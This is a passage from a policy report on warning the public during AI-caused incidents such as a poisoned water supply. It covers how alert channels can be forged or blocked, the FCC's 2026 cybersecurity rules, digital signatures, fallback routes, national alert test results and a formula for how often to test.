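The templates should be arranged by effect, so that an officer looks under "unsafe water" rather than "AI incident". Sutton and her co-authors intend the Lexicon for software in which officials choose sentences from menus. With menus, a duty officer who has four minutes left can fill in the place and time and use the remaining minutes to check them.

A language model could help prepare the templates by suggesting plainer phrases, shortening drafts or producing a first translation for a human to correct. Letting it write the alert during an incident is harder to justify. It might add a detail that nobody reported, and the officer would have to check every word under pressure. The model might also come from the company whose system has just failed.

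## Protecting the channel from forgery and attack

An AI agent capable of taking over a water plant might also be able to break into the county's alert system, as might a person who used AI to attack the plant. Unlike a flood, which can knock out phone masts by chance, either attacker might target the masts that carry the warning or send people a false all-clear.

A good record in natural disasters is weak evidence that an alert system would work in an AI incident, because an attacker may try to disable the alerts. Suppose a county's phone alerts fail in 1 per cent of storms. If attackers who target the county's water supply also try to disable the alerts, and succeed one time in four, the alerts will fail in about a quarter of those attacks.

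An attacker could forge an alert, block a real one or make people doubt it, and a single break-in may do all three. The Latvian news report *Ukrainā uzlauzta gaisa trauksmes sistēma* (Jauns.lv) describes an attack on Ukraine's official air-raid app. Users received false warnings of radiation and street fighting, and the Ukrainian air force blamed Russia. The government switched the app off for a time to stop the messages, which also kept it from sending real warnings. Officials told people to listen for sirens and loudspeakers and follow notices from local authorities.

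No published account of the attacks in this section attributes them to an AI agent. The attacks are good evidence of where alert systems are weak, but an agent might attack several weak points at once.

### Weak points between the sender and the phone

Anyone who steals a duty officer's log-in can send an alert that looks genuine at every later stage. The usual defence is to require something besides a password, such as a physical key. Hawaii also requires two people to approve an alert. It adopted this rule to prevent mistakes, but the rule also helps against stolen log-ins if the two officers use separate accounts and computers. An attacker who controls the network both officers work on may still be able to give both approvals.

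American officials normally write their alerts in software from a private company, which may serve hundreds of other authorities. In November 2025, criminals attacked one such service, CodeRED, with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Authorities in many states lost the service. The attackers also stole residents' contact details, which could help someone send those residents convincing false warnings. The company abandoned the damaged system and moved customers to a new one using a backup from March 2025, so people who had signed up since then could be missing from the lists.

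An alert sent through a supplier's software can fail without anyone noticing, as happened during a wildfire near Reno, Nevada. KUNR's *Hawk Fire alert failure illustrates flaws in national system* (2026) reports that Washoe County's emergency manager thought she had sent alerts to radio and television on 22 August. They never aired, and the county found out only when the station asked about them in early September. The manager said the software company blamed staff for not selecting the broadcast option, which she disputes. Nobody has suggested an attack, but an attacker who blocked the alerts could have gone unnoticed for just as long. During an emergency, somebody in the office should therefore listen to a local station as well as watch a phone.

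The software sends the alert to FEMA's IPAWS gateway. There seems to be no public record of a break-in there, but losing the gateway would stop both phone alerts and the internet feed to broadcasters. FEMA is responsible for the gateway's security, so the communications regulator's new rules do not cover it.

Broadcasters have been the easiest target. In late 2025, intruders took over the audio of several American radio stations, including ESPN 97.5 in Houston and a public radio station in the Richmond area of Virginia. They broadcast alert tones, a song containing racial slurs, and promotional material. Radio Ink, a trade magazine, wrote that they had broken into Emergency Alert System equipment, but the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026) says they entered through poorly secured equipment that handles a station's sound. If so, the intruders could play the alert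 tones without defeating the alert system, and listeners had no way to tell that no authority had sent them.

Similar attacks go back more than a decade. The FCC's chairman recalled in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) that television viewers in several states once received an alert saying that the dead were rising from their graves. Cable customers in one county also received a false alert about a "radiological hazard", which was much easier to believe.

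The last link is the radio signal from the mast to the phone. In *This is Your President Speaking* (2019), Gyuhong Lee and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder showed that a transmitter posing as a mast could make nearby phones display a false emergency alert, because phones do not check who sent a cell broadcast. They estimated that a few portable transmitters could reach most of the phones in a 50,000-seat stadium. The attack's range is too short to deceive a whole state, but a false alert could start a dangerous rush for the exits at a football match.

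The FCC says nobody has reported a successful attack of this kind on American phone alerts. This is somewhat reassuring, but police in Britain and elsewhere have arrested people for using fake masts to send scam texts, so criminals already have similar equipment.

An attacker may be able to make people distrust the system without accessing it. TV Technology's *Broadcasters to Conduct EAS Test Today* describes conspiracy theories that spread before a national test, after disruptions to email, flights and online banking. The test had been scheduled months in advance, but FEMA still felt it had to respond on X. A real alert during unexplained outages would probably attract more suspicion, and an attacker could add to it with false posts.

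### What the FCC required in June 2026

The FCC had urged broadcasters to secure their equipment in 2020, 2022 and 2025, but successful attacks continued into 2026. On 25 June 2026 it voted 3–0 to make some of its advice compulsory. The rules apply to radio and television stations and to cable and satellite operators, and they create three duties:

- Change every default password before using equipment on air, and change any password that may have leaked. New passwords need at least 15 characters, must not use dictionary words and must not be in use elsewhere. Equally secure methods of logging in are allowed.
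- Test and install manufacturers' security updates promptly.
- Put the equipment behind a firewall, or separate it from other networks in a similar way, so that only authorised people and devices can manage it remotely.

These duties are basic, but many stations had neglected them. REC Networks, which advises small broadcasters, told the FCC that it had found 730 alert devices whose log-in pages were open to anyone on the internet. The 2023 national test also showed that many stations had outdated equipment.

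The rules cover the alert devices, the links that carry sound from studio to transmitter, and other remotely managed equipment that can put material on air. A cable industry group wanted the rules to cover only the alert devices, but the FCC refused. That seems right, because the intruders in 2025 came in through other equipment.

The duties took effect on 29 September 2026, according to the final rule (Federal Register, 2026). Six days earlier, Hormell (2026) reported in *FCC Answers FAQ On EAS Cybersecurity Changes* that new FCC guidance had narrowed the range of equipment the password rule covers. It is too early to know how many stations have complied.

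The FCC expects compliance to cost no more than $26 million a year across about 25,800 broadcasters and operators, or roughly $1,000 and ten hours of work each. That is cheap if it prevents even one believable false alert. But a volunteer-run station may face the expense all at once, when it has to pay someone to set up a firewall.

### The security plans that the FCC dropped

In 2022 the FCC proposed much broader rules, which would have required broadcasters and the mobile companies that carry phone alerts to certify each year that they had a plan for managing cybersecurity risks. The plans would have included the three duties the FCC has now adopted, plus extra log-in checks where suitable, replacing equipment too old for updates, and wiping old devices before disposal. Companies would also have had to report break-ins to the FCC.

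Broadcasters objected mainly to the cost. The FCC had estimated that each plan would take ten hours a year, but National Public Radio (NPR) said it would take at least ten times as long. Native Public Media, which represents Native American stations, expected a plan to cost tens of thousands of dollars to write and carry out. Some broadcasters also feared that the FCC would penalise them for being attacked. The FCC accepted that it had overlooked the cost of carrying out the plans, and concluded that fixing the weaknesses attackers were using would be better value. It dropped the reporting duty because another federal agency was preparing a similar rule for critical infrastructure.

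This is a reasonable decision for a small station, where a plan copied from a template would probably help less than a new password. It is harder to justify for the national mobile companies, which can afford proper planning and would carry the most important alerts. The FCC also left these companies out of the three duties, because it had no reports of successful attacks on phone alerts. But an AI agent that is good at finding software flaws could use attacks that criminals have not used so far.

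The FCC also declined to require protection against fake masts. AT&T and a mobile industry group preferred to leave this to the international body that writes mobile standards, which published a study of possible solutions in 2023. A national fix would be awkward because phones would need a current list of trusted senders for every country their owners visit, and a phone with an old list might reject a genuine warning. Still, the FCC could have set a date to revisit the problem.

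### What a digital signature proves

The most important proposal still open would require stations to check who sent each alert that reaches them over the internet. The sender's computer runs the message through a formula that produces a short string of characters called a hash. If anyone changes a word of the message, the hash changes. The sender then uses a secret number, the private key, to turn the hash into a digital signature. The station uses a matching public key to confirm that the signature was made with that private key for that message. The public key is safe to share because it cannot be used to make signatures.

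IPAWS signs every alert it passes on, and stations must reject an alert with an invalid signature. But FCC rules still let stations broadcast an internet alert that has no signature. Someone who can get a false message to a station's equipment may therefore be more likely to succeed by omitting the signature than by faking one. The FCC allowed unsigned alerts in 2018 because many local authorities did not yet use IPAWS. More than 2,000 federal, state and local bodies now use it, so this reason is much weaker.

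A valid signature proves that the message came from someone with the private key and has not been altered since, but not that the person was entitled to use the key or that the danger is real. If a thief logs in as a county official and sends an alert, IPAWS will accept it as the county's and add its own valid signature.

The table shows what a signature requirement would change. The entries are judgments based on the current rules and the FCC's proposal.

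| Attack | Do signatures stop it now? | Would they if every internet alert needed one? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a signed alert on its way to a station | Yes | Yes |
| Sending a station a forged alert with no signature | Not reliably | Yes |
| Sending an alert from a stolen account | No | No |
| Playing alert tones through a station's hijacked audio link | No | No |
| Forging an alert on the older relay between stations | No | No, unless the FCC extends the rule |
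| Sending a false phone alert from a fake mast | No | No |

The proposal is worth adopting, but it would not have stopped the hijackings of late 2025. Passwords and firewalls defend against those. The best protection against a stolen account is a second officer with a separate log-in and a fast way to suspend the account. Each authority should know whom to call at FEMA, at any hour, to have its account blocked.

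Many stations also pick up alerts through an older relay, by listening to another station whose broadcast carries the alert's details as coded sounds. This relay does not need the internet, but it is difficult to protect because the sounds have little room for a signature. An advisory group to the FCC calculated in 2018 that one common type of signature would add 8.6 seconds. If each of four stations in a chain added that much, the last would be about 34 seconds late. That delay could be disastrous for an earthquake warning but would hardly matter for an alert about tap water, for which officials might have 20 minutes.

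A more serious problem is that stations need the internet to renew the certificates that contain the public keys, and these certificates typically last a year. If an attack cut the connection for long enough, a station might reject a genuine alert because its certificate for the sender had expired. In the 2023 national test, only 23 of 20,682 participants reported any trouble with signatures on internet alerts, but the internet was working that day.

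The FCC has asked whether it should let only a few bodies in each state sign alerts on the relay. This looks more practical than giving every station a signing key, because there would be fewer keys to manage and fewer that could be stolen. The FCC should first test the idea with the radios people already own, since some switch on automatically when they detect the sounds that alerts use now.

### A common number for each alert

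Another proposal would give each phone alert one number that every network would use. Mobile companies currently assign their own numbers, so a phone that moves from one company's network to another can show the same alert twice. One company uses different numbers on different generations of its own network, which the FCC thinks may explain some of the repeated alerts during the 2025 Los Angeles fires.

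A common number would let phones recognise and ignore the copies. It would not prove that an alert was genuine, because a forger could invent a number or copy a real one. It would still help security indirectly, because people who often get stray alerts may stop trusting alerts or switch them off.

The FCC is also considering whether mobile companies should repeat an alert at least once a minute while it is active. Some companies now repeat it throughout, while others send it only once or a few times. If an attacker disabled the masts for five minutes as an alert went out, people on some networks would get it when service returned and others would never see it. This modest change might do more than the common number to protect people during an attack.

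The period for comments on all these proposals has closed, but the FCC had not decided on any of them by early October 2026.

### Fallback routes and what they cost

An authority should assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed. In the earlier example, one channel fails in a quarter of attacks. If a second channel is just as vulnerable but shares nothing with the first, both fail in about 6 per cent of attacks (0.25 × 0.25). If both depend on the same supplier or log-in, they could fail together in close to 25 per cent.

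The costs below are rough estimates for one American county, not quotations.

| Fallback | Likely cost | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A direct link to a local radio station | A few thousand dollars, plus time for drills | The station has no power, or residents have no battery radio |
| Sirens with batteries and their own radio controls | $25,000 to $50,000 for each siren | Dead batteries, or someone imitating the control signal |
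| Satellite phones or two-way radios for staff | $1,000 to $2,000 for each handset, plus any subscription | Dead batteries, or contact numbers stored only on a computer |
| A second place to send alerts from | A few thousand dollars a year for a borrowed desk; about five salaries for one staffed day and night | Using the same supplier, accounts or internet connection as the first |

Radio is the most useful backup, because it can explain what to do and many people can listen in a car. The FCC has kept the older relay between stations for this reason, although some in the industry wanted to retire it. Public safety officials told the FCC that the relay's protected transmitters reach more than 90 per cent of the population. Alerts sent over the relay are among the easier ones to forge, so the country would be relying on one of its less secure channels when the others had failed. That is acceptable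 for a backup, since the alternative may be no warning.

A county should ask its local stations whether their alert equipment works, because FCC rules let a station stay on air for up to 60 days with equipment too defective to take part in the alert system. The FCC decided in June to keep that allowance. The county and the stations should also agree on a code phrase and keep it on paper. Otherwise, a presenter who hears a familiar official's voice on the telephone cannot quickly rule out an AI-generated copy.

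Sirens can be attacked even if they do not rely on the internet. In April 2017, somebody used a radio signal to set off all 156 of Dallas's outdoor sirens late at night, and residents flooded the emergency number with calls. Newer controls can use encryption, though replacing old ones adds to the cost. Officials should also tell residents beforehand which station to turn to when a siren sounds.

Staff need a way to reach one another without the network that is under attack. In the water-plant example, the officer rings the plant's registered number, which won't work if the attack has disabled the telephones. A two-way radio at the plant would solve that problem. An intruder may also be reading the authority's email, so staff should not use it to discuss whether to shut down a compromised account.

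For most counties, a borrowed desk in a neighbouring county is a better second site than a new building. It should have software from a different supplier, because a second office that also used CodeRED would not have helped CodeRED's customers. It should also have a separate internet connection and permission on file to send alerts for the first county's area. The two counties could host each other at little extra cost.

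### If the power or the phone network fails

Many phone masts have backup batteries that last only a few hours, and some have no backup at all. Once a mast loses power, even a charged phone is of little use for receiving alerts. Battery and car radios still work as long as a station has fuel for its generator. Sirens work only until their batteries run down. Deaf residents and people asleep behind closed windows may miss both warnings, so a county should keep a printed list of people who have asked for a personal visit.

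Visiting every home would take too long. If 50 teams each reached 30 homes an hour, they would need more than 13 hours to cover a town of 20,000 homes. Cars with loudspeakers are faster, but officials would have to decide where to send them first. If the water were poisoned, they should probably start with hospitals, care homes and schools. Meanwhile, engineers could close the main valves by hand. This would protect people who never hear the warning, but it would leave the town without water to fight fires.

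## National test schedules and what the tests have found

Few places send phone alerts often enough to discover faults through ordinary use. Multnomah County in Oregon, which includes Portland, sent eight between September 2020 and August 2025, seven of them on a single day (Higgins, 2025, *Initial Findings from Multnomah County’s Test of the Wireless Emergency Alert System*). Tests therefore provide much of the evidence on whether a warning about an AI incident would reach people.

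### Schedules in eight countries

The American rows in this table come mainly from Hagood's *IPAWS National Test*, a presentation by FEMA's test engineering manager. The last six rows are based on general knowledge of each country's usual practice, not official calendars, so planners should check them before relying on them.

| Country | What officials test | How often | What the public notices | What requires it |
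|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Each station's alert equipment | Weekly, at times the station picks | A few seconds of tones | FCC rules |
| United States | Relay of a state or regional message by stations and cable channels | Monthly | A short interruption | FCC rules |
| United States | A national alert on radio and television, sometimes on phones too | At least every three years; last on 17 November 2026 | About a minute's interruption, and a loud tone if phones are included | IPAWS Modernization Act of 2015 |
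| United Kingdom | Phone alerts | No fixed interval; 23 April 2023 and 7 September 2025 | A siren sound for up to ten seconds | A government commitment |
| Germany | Sirens, phones, apps and broadcasts together | Yearly, in September | Alerts on several channels at once | Agreement between federal and state governments |
| Netherlands | Sirens and phone alerts | Sirens monthly; phones usually twice a year | Both | Unclear |
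| France | Sirens; phone alerts in local exercises | Sirens monthly | Sirens, and phones near an exercise | Unclear |
| Japan | J-Alert, including local loudspeakers | Several times a year | Loudspeakers in many towns | Unclear |
| Canada | Phones, radio and television | Usually twice a year in most provinces | All three | Regulator's rules |
| Australia | A new cell broadcast service | No established interval | Phone alerts | Unclear |

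In the United States, the tests that cover the most of the system are run least often. A weekly test shows that one station's equipment can produce the right tones. Only the national test checks whether a message from FEMA reaches the whole country.

British ministers have promised to test "regularly", according to the University of Wolverhampton's notice *Emergency alerts will be tested on all UK phones on 7 September* (2025), but there seems to be no fixed interval. The two national tests were 29 months apart.

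The American law's limit of three years between national tests applies to the system as a whole, not to each channel. FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS) 2023 National Test FAQs* (2023) explains that a national test "can include" phones, broadcasting and other channels, so FEMA can comply without testing all of them. The overall limit also seems to be somewhat flexible. Officials scheduled the 2026 test for after the midterm elections, three years and 44 days after the previous one, which made it about six weeks late if the law counts from date to date.

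### How American broadcasters performed

In October 2023, 96.6 per cent of the stations and other companies taking part in the Emergency Alert System received the national test message, and 93.6 per cent relayed it. In 2021 the figures were 89.3 and 87.1 per cent. *FCC Releases October 2023 National EAS Test Report* (2024), a summary for Michigan broadcasters, says the FCC attributes the increase to sending the 2023 message as a CAP alert over the internet as well as through the older relay between stations. The 2021 test used only the relay.

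The FCC's explanation is plausible, and it makes the lower 2021 figures more relevant to some AI incidents. If an attack cut off the internet, stations would again depend on the relay, and in 2021 about one in eight failed to pass the message on. Some stations will have replaced their equipment since then. Internet trouble already accounted for 6.1 per cent of the problems with receiving the alert in 2023, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Report Notes Internet Failures in Emergency Alert Test* (2024).

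Of the devices with fully current software, 97 per cent received the message and 95 per cent relayed it, compared with 90 and 85 per cent of those too old for updates. Participants reported less than a third as many performance problems as in 2021, but more equipment failures and more incorrectly configured devices.

The worst results came from American territories in the Pacific. In the Northern Mariana Islands, 20 per cent of participants relayed the test, compared with 33.3 per cent in Guam and 66.7 per cent in American Samoa. These territories have few stations, so one or two faults can change the percentage a great deal, but residents also have few other stations to turn to when one fails.

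All these percentages count each station equally, regardless of the size of its audience. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, asked 800 American adults online how they had received the 2023 test. CTA (2023) reports that 95 per cent got it by phone, 15 per cent by television and 6 per cent by radio. More than nine in ten stations broadcast the test, but most people were not watching or listening at 2:20 on a Wednesday afternoon.

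### The November 2026 test

The next national test, on 17 November 2026, covered radio and television but not phones. FEMA left out phones because it had tested phone alerts in 2023, according to ABC News' *FEMA Emergency Alert System* (2026). The message went out at about 2:20pm Eastern time and took less than a minute. In CNN's *‘This is only a test’* (2026), a Homeland Security official said the test went smoothly.

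It will take months to find out how smoothly the test went. Stations had 48 hours to file a short report and have until 4 January 2027 to file a detailed one, according to the Massachusetts broadcasters' notice *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau announces nationwide test* (2026). After the 2023 test, FEMA said in *National Emergency Alert Test Results* (2023) that the analysis could take about four months, but the FCC's report came out after almost nine. If the FCC takes as long this time, it will publish the results in August 2027.

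Those results will not show how well phone alerts work, though phone alerts reached 95 per cent of adults in 2023. Local officials send phone alerts all the time, but these do not test a step that national alerts require, in which each mobile company matches the alert to every mast it owns. Because of that step, the three largest companies took between 37 and 56 seconds to pass on the alert in the 2021 national test. In 2022, they typically passed on a local alert in less than a second. FEMA could still argue that leaving phones out spared the public a fright.

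Phones have also changed since 2023. On The Alerting Authority's *Do Alerts Really Work*, a podcast for emergency managers, one speaker complained that nobody had told the officials who send alerts that maps had started to appear with them. If FEMA waits another three years and then includes phones, national phone tests will be six years apart. Testing phones sooner would be better, since an AI-run attack on several regions at once is one of the few emergencies that might call for a national alert.

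### How many phones get the message

Phones do not confirm that they have received a cell broadcast, so somebody has to ask people whether their phones sounded. On the day of the 2023 test, FEMA announced that every participating mobile company had received the alert, but this referred to the companies' computers and did not show whether the public's phones had received it.

In September 2022 the FCC asked 37 emergency agencies to run small local tests. The agencies placed volunteers inside the target area and told them to fill in a survey whether or not the alert arrived. The FCC's *September 2022 WEA Performance Exercise* (2023) found no significant difference between mobile companies, between phone makers, or between urban and rural areas.

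In the largest study, FEMA paid RAND to survey the public after the 2023 test. RAND's *Alerting the Nation* (2024) describes the survey's aims, and The Alerting Authority's *Do Wireless Emergency Alerts Really Reach the Public* reports that more than 80,000 people answered within hours. Light Reading's *T-Mobile, Dish, AT&T, others report hiccups with emergency alert test* reports that AT&T surveyed its own staff. The British government estimated that around 7% of compatible devices didn't get the April 2023 alert, according to the BBC's *Around 7% of compatible devices didn't get emergency alert, government says*.

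| Test | Reported reach | Method |
|---|---|---|
| US national, 2021 | 89.8% of volunteers | Volunteers' reports to the FCC |
| US local, September 2022 | 91.1% of 518 volunteers in the target areas | Volunteers' reports to the FCC |
| US national, October 2023 | About 91% of adults with a working mobile phone | RAND's survey of more than 80,000 people |
| US national, October 2023 | 95% of adults | CTA's online survey of 800 people |
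| US national, October 2023 | More than 99.3% of respondents | AT&T's voluntary survey of over 1,000 staff |
| UK national, April 2023 | About 93% of compatible devices | Government estimate |

RAND's figure is the most useful because its survey was very large and did not depend on volunteers recruited for the test. CTA asked whether people had "received/heard" the alert, so its figure might include people who only heard a colleague's phone. AT&T's employees are probably far from typical of the public in receiving alerts.

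The British estimate covers only compatible phones, about 80 per cent of the total. If 93 per cent of those sounded, the alert reached roughly 74 per cent of all British phones (0.80 × 0.93). The other 7 per cent of compatible phones includes those that were off, in aeroplane mode or opted out. The department first told the BBC that 20 per cent of compatible phones had missed the alert, then withdrew the figure. Ng reports that the Prime Minister said "tens of millions" of phones had sounded in the September 2025 test, which is hard to convert to a percentage.

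Some groups reported receiving the alert at lower rates than RAND's average. People in more rural areas were less likely to say they had received it. People over 65 reported the lowest rates of any age group, and owners of less common phone brands reported lower rates than owners of major brands. RAND cautions that these figures are self-reported. Some older people may have received the alert without recognising it, since they were the least likely to have heard of the system. Disabled people reported slightly lower receipt, but most of that difference disappeared after RAND allowed for other factors.

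The 91 per cent figure probably also overstates how many people would receive the alerts an AI incident would usually need. FEMA used a national alert in its test. Americans cannot switch these off, but they can switch off a county's warning about its water, so a national test cannot measure how many people would miss an alert because they had opted out. RAND found that people with subsidised phones were almost three times as likely as others to have opted out of some alerts, although they were slightly more likely to receive the national test.

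Since 2024, the FCC has let each county run up to two live phone tests a year. Multnomah County ran its first in August 2025 because FEMA made it a condition of holding a training workshop there. Almost 8,000 people who got the alert answered a survey, and 91 per cent of them were inside the county. Higgins infers from this that little of the alert spilled over the county border. That may be right, but the survey does not show what share of residents received the alert. The county had asked for that information through the state, but the mobile companies did not provide it.

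Higgins also surveyed people who had missed the alert. Seventy per cent of them were in or near Portland, where coverage is good, so the report suggests that phone settings were more often to blame than weak signals. This inference is shaky, because most of the county's residents live in Portland, so most of the people who missed the alert would be there whatever the cause. Many of these people did not know how their phones were set, which is better evidence that settings were to blame.

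### Minutes lost after sending

The FCC's 2022 exercise also measured the delay from when FEMA's gateway received the alert to when people said it appeared on their phones. The median was between one and two minutes, but a tenth of respondents reported 24 minutes or more, and one in a hundred reported at least 91 minutes. The networks took less than a second, so most of the long delays must have arisen elsewhere. Some phones may have had no signal, and some people may not have looked at theirs right away or misremembered the time.

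The tenth of people who are slowest to see the alert matter in the case of the poisoned water supply, where residents had 20 minutes to notice it and act. If 91 per cent of people get the alert and 90 per cent of those see it within 24 minutes, about 82 per cent of the town is warned in that time. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different sets of respondents. It suggests that the authority should start its other methods, such as loudspeaker cars, immediately instead of waiting to see how well the alert worked.

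AT&T had better results in 2023, when 85 per cent of its staff saw the alert within a minute and 90 per cent within three. It also reported that a cut fibre cable in Texas had disabled about 30 mobile sites serving 12 cities, which may have affected 35,000 customers. Those sites would have sent the alert if they were working again before it expired. T-Mobile found a fault on some Android phones, and Dish said, without giving details, that some of its customers' devices had not received the alert.

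Some people outside the target areas received the 2022 test alerts. Half the phones that sounded outside the target area were more than 3.13 miles beyond it. Newer phones are supposed to stay silent outside the area, but about two-thirds of the 56 that the FCC checked there sounded anyway. From this small sample, the FCC estimates that the true figure is between 54 and 80 per cent. After a water alert, people in the next town might therefore stop drinking safe water, which is a nuisance but much less serious than evacuating because of an order meant for another area.

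### Faults that appear when several messages go out together

Dowden (2023), the minister responsible, told Parliament that British officials approved the April 2023 test at 14:59:08 and the networks sent it within seconds. The alert had two versions, one in English and one in English and Welsh, and some customers of the Three network got neither because Three's system had trouble handling more than one message. A test with a single version might not have revealed the fault. Three said the next day that its engineers had fixed it.

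The test found smaller problems too. An automatic spelling correction changed the Welsh for "safe" to "Vogel", which is not a Welsh word. A few masts kept broadcasting after the test ended, so some phones sounded more than once. A small number of people said they could not make or receive calls afterwards, according to the IET's *Review to investigate why some phones did not receive emergency alert*. This would be the most serious of these problems if the alert caused it, because people often need to call someone after a warning.

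In the September 2025 test, some users, including a BBC reporter, received garbled text. A government spokesperson said that the message "was broadcast correctly" and that the mobile companies had confirmed the test ran as expected, Durbin (2025) reported for the BBC. Both accounts could be true, since a phone can badly display a message that the network sent correctly, but those users would still have been left with an unreadable warning.

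Germany had a problem similar to Three's, but on a larger scale. At its first national warning day in September 2020, the central warning reached the official phone app about half an hour late because local control rooms had sent their own warnings through the same system at the same time and overloaded it. The interior ministry called the test a failure, but it was better to find the fault in a test than during a real attack.

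The faults at Three and in Germany are the test results most relevant to AI incidents. Most tests send one message from one place, and a flood usually involves one river basin and a few senders. But if AI agents attacked water companies in 30 counties in one afternoon, 30 authorities might send alerts within minutes of one another, each in more than one language.

### Stricter tests for sirens and staff

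American nuclear plants test their sirens much more often than anyone tests phone alerts. Federal guidance has long called for a silent test every two weeks, a brief "growl" at low volume every three months and a full sounding once a year. The silent test checks that the siren's controls respond.

For many years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also scored each plant on the percentage of its siren tests that succeeded over the past year. The commission is likely to inspect a plant more closely if its score falls below 94 per cent. The score gives operators a reason to repair faults before an emergency and lets the public compare plants. No similar score exists for a county's phone alerts.

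Because the score is an average, it can hide a local failure. A plant that tests 100 sirens 26 times a year carries out 2,600 siren tests, of which 156 can fail before the score drops below 94 per cent. Six sirens that were dead all year would account for all 156 failures. If those six were in the same valley, the people living there would have no working siren, but the plant's score would still be acceptable. An authority that adopted this method for AI alerts should publish the worst area's result as well as the average.

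FEMA also requires each authority that sends alerts to send a successful practice message to a test version of the gateway every month. A real alert does not count towards this requirement. According to FEMA's *Alerting Authorities*, an authority that misses one month gets a reminder, and after two in a row FEMA also tells the state. After three, the authority loses access to the live system until it completes a practice message.

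The rule seems sensible. *Monthly Proficiency Demonstrations*, a FEMA training presentation by Kenyon and Meyers, lists reducing mistaken alerts as one purpose of the practice messages, along with practising the wording and building templates. The penalty is rather severe, since it falls partly on residents, who would then have to rely on the state or a neighbouring county for a warning. But an office that has not managed to send a practice message for three months might well fail to send a real one.

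The larger gap is that the requirement applies to the office, not to each officer. CivicPlus' *IPAWS Monthly Proficiency Demonstration*, a software supplier's help page, confirms that one message a month is enough for the whole agency. If six duty officers took turns, each would practise twice a year. If the same officer always sent the message, the other five might never practise, and one of them could be alone on the night shift when the water plant reports an incident.

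FEMA acknowledges in its *IPAWS Monthly Proficiency Demonstration Scenarios* that the monthly task "can become routine and boring", and it offers short scenarios to go with the practice message. These take 10 to 12 minutes and would be an easy way to introduce AI incidents. Officers could practise on a forged evacuation order one month and a treatment plant with unreliable screens the next.

### What delivery tests leave out

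Officials decide to hold a national test months in advance, and by the time it begins they have set the time, approved the wording and warned the public. In Britain, the approval came 52 seconds before three o'clock, as the minister's staff had planned, to avoid interrupting events that began on the hour. In Valencia, where nobody had planned when to send the alert, officials took most of three hours to decide. Valencia's system would have passed a delivery test, because it worked once somebody used it.

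The table shows which parts of a warning each test covers. The entries are judgments. The last row describes the drills that American nuclear plants hold for their emergency staff.

| Test | Noticing the danger | Deciding to send | Delivering the alert | People acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National tests in the US and UK | No | No | Yes | No |
| Silent siren tests | No | No | As far as the siren's controls | No |
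| FEMA's monthly practice | No | Only writing and sending the message | As far as the test gateway | No |
| Nuclear emergency drills | Simulated | Yes | Partly | Rarely |

The national tests could hardly measure whether people act, because the message tells them no action is needed, but surveys afterwards can show whether people understood the message. *Wireless emergency alerts* (Bean and Grevstad, 2023) surveyed 1,056 people after the 2021 test and found that many did not understand what the phone system was for, particularly its "National Alert" category. RAND found two years later that about a third of adults had never heard of the system by name. People can obey a clear warning without knowing what the system is called, but those who don't recognise it may spend longer checking that the alert is genuine.

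These omissions matter because the national tests measure delivery, which has the least room for improvement, at least in places with good coverage. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 50 per cent chance that officials decide in time, that the alert reaches 91 per cent of people, and that half of those act on it. On average, about 23 per cent of the people at risk would be protected (0.5 × 0.91 × 0.5). Perfect delivery would increase that share to 25 per cent, while raising the chance of a timely decision to 80 per cent would increase it to 36 per cent.

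Staff decisions are harder to test than transmission masts, but the nuclear industry tests them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission measures how often a plant's staff classify an emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective action both correctly and on time. It counts drills as well as real events, and gives closer attention to plants that score below 90 per cent over two years. A county could test decisions about water supply alerts in the same way. The water plant would phone the duty desk with a mock report, and an observer would time how long the officer took to get a finished message to FEMA's test gateway. Some of the mock reports should describe incidents that do not justify an alert, so that officers do not learn to send one every time.

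## Working out how often to test

An alert system is rarely used, so a fault in it can stay hidden until somebody tests the system or needs it. Emergency valves and fire pumps have the same problem, and engineers use a simple formula to estimate how much of the time such equipment is broken without anyone knowing. The formula suits equipment better than people, so an authority needs other evidence to decide how often its officers should practise.

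### How long faults stay hidden

Suppose hidden faults arise *r* times a year and tests are *T* years apart. A fault is equally likely to arise at any time between tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval, *T*/2. The system is therefore out of action for about *rT*/2 of the time. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, a guidance note from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives this formula for safety equipment that operators seldom need.

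The formula exaggerates when *rT* is large, because a system that has already failed cannot fail again. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, set out the exact method. The chance that the system has failed by time *t* after a test is 1 − e^(−*rt*), and the average of this over the whole interval is

1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*).

The table assumes that *r* is 0.1, or one disabling fault every ten years on average. That figure is only an illustration.

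| Time between tests | Out of action, simple formula | Out of action, exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 15% | 13.6% |
| Two years | 10% | 9.4% |
| One year | 5% | 4.8% |
| One month | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| One day | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With tests every three years, the longest interval American law allows between national tests, an alert would have about a one in seven chance of failing when people needed it. Monthly tests would cut that chance to about one in 240. HSE's rule of thumb is to test much more often than real emergencies occur, because otherwise an emergency may well reveal a fault before a test does.

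These figures assume that staff repair every fault as soon as a test finds it, but repairs can take longer or fail. Hargreaves told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that the mobile company Three had noticed a problem before Britain's 2023 national test and thought it had fixed it. The test showed that the fault remained, and it affected about 5 million phones. If each repair took a month, the system would be out of action for a further 0.8 per cent of the time (0.1 × 1/12), which is twice the hidden downtime with monthly tests. However, staff would know the system was down and could rely on radio or sirens until it was repaired.

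The formula also assumes that faults and emergencies are unrelated. That is reasonable for a worn-out battery but wrong when an attacker disables the alerts, and more frequent tests will not help much against such an attack.

### Tests that check only part of the system

A monthly practice message to a closed test gateway cannot reveal a fault in a phone mast or in the public's phones. HSE gives the example of a valve that operators can test fully only when the plant shuts down, every four years. With no other tests, the valve is out of action for 3.2 per cent of the time. A partial test every three months cuts this to 1.5 per cent. But even if operators ran the partial test every hour, the figure would fall only to 1.4 per cent, because nearly all the remaining downtime comes from faults that the partial test cannot detect.

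The same is true of alerts. Suppose that a closed test finds 80 per cent of faults and only a full test, which reaches ordinary phones, finds the rest. With *r* still at 0.1, the first group arises at a rate of 0.08 a year and the second at 0.02. Monthly closed tests and three-yearly full tests then give a downtime of

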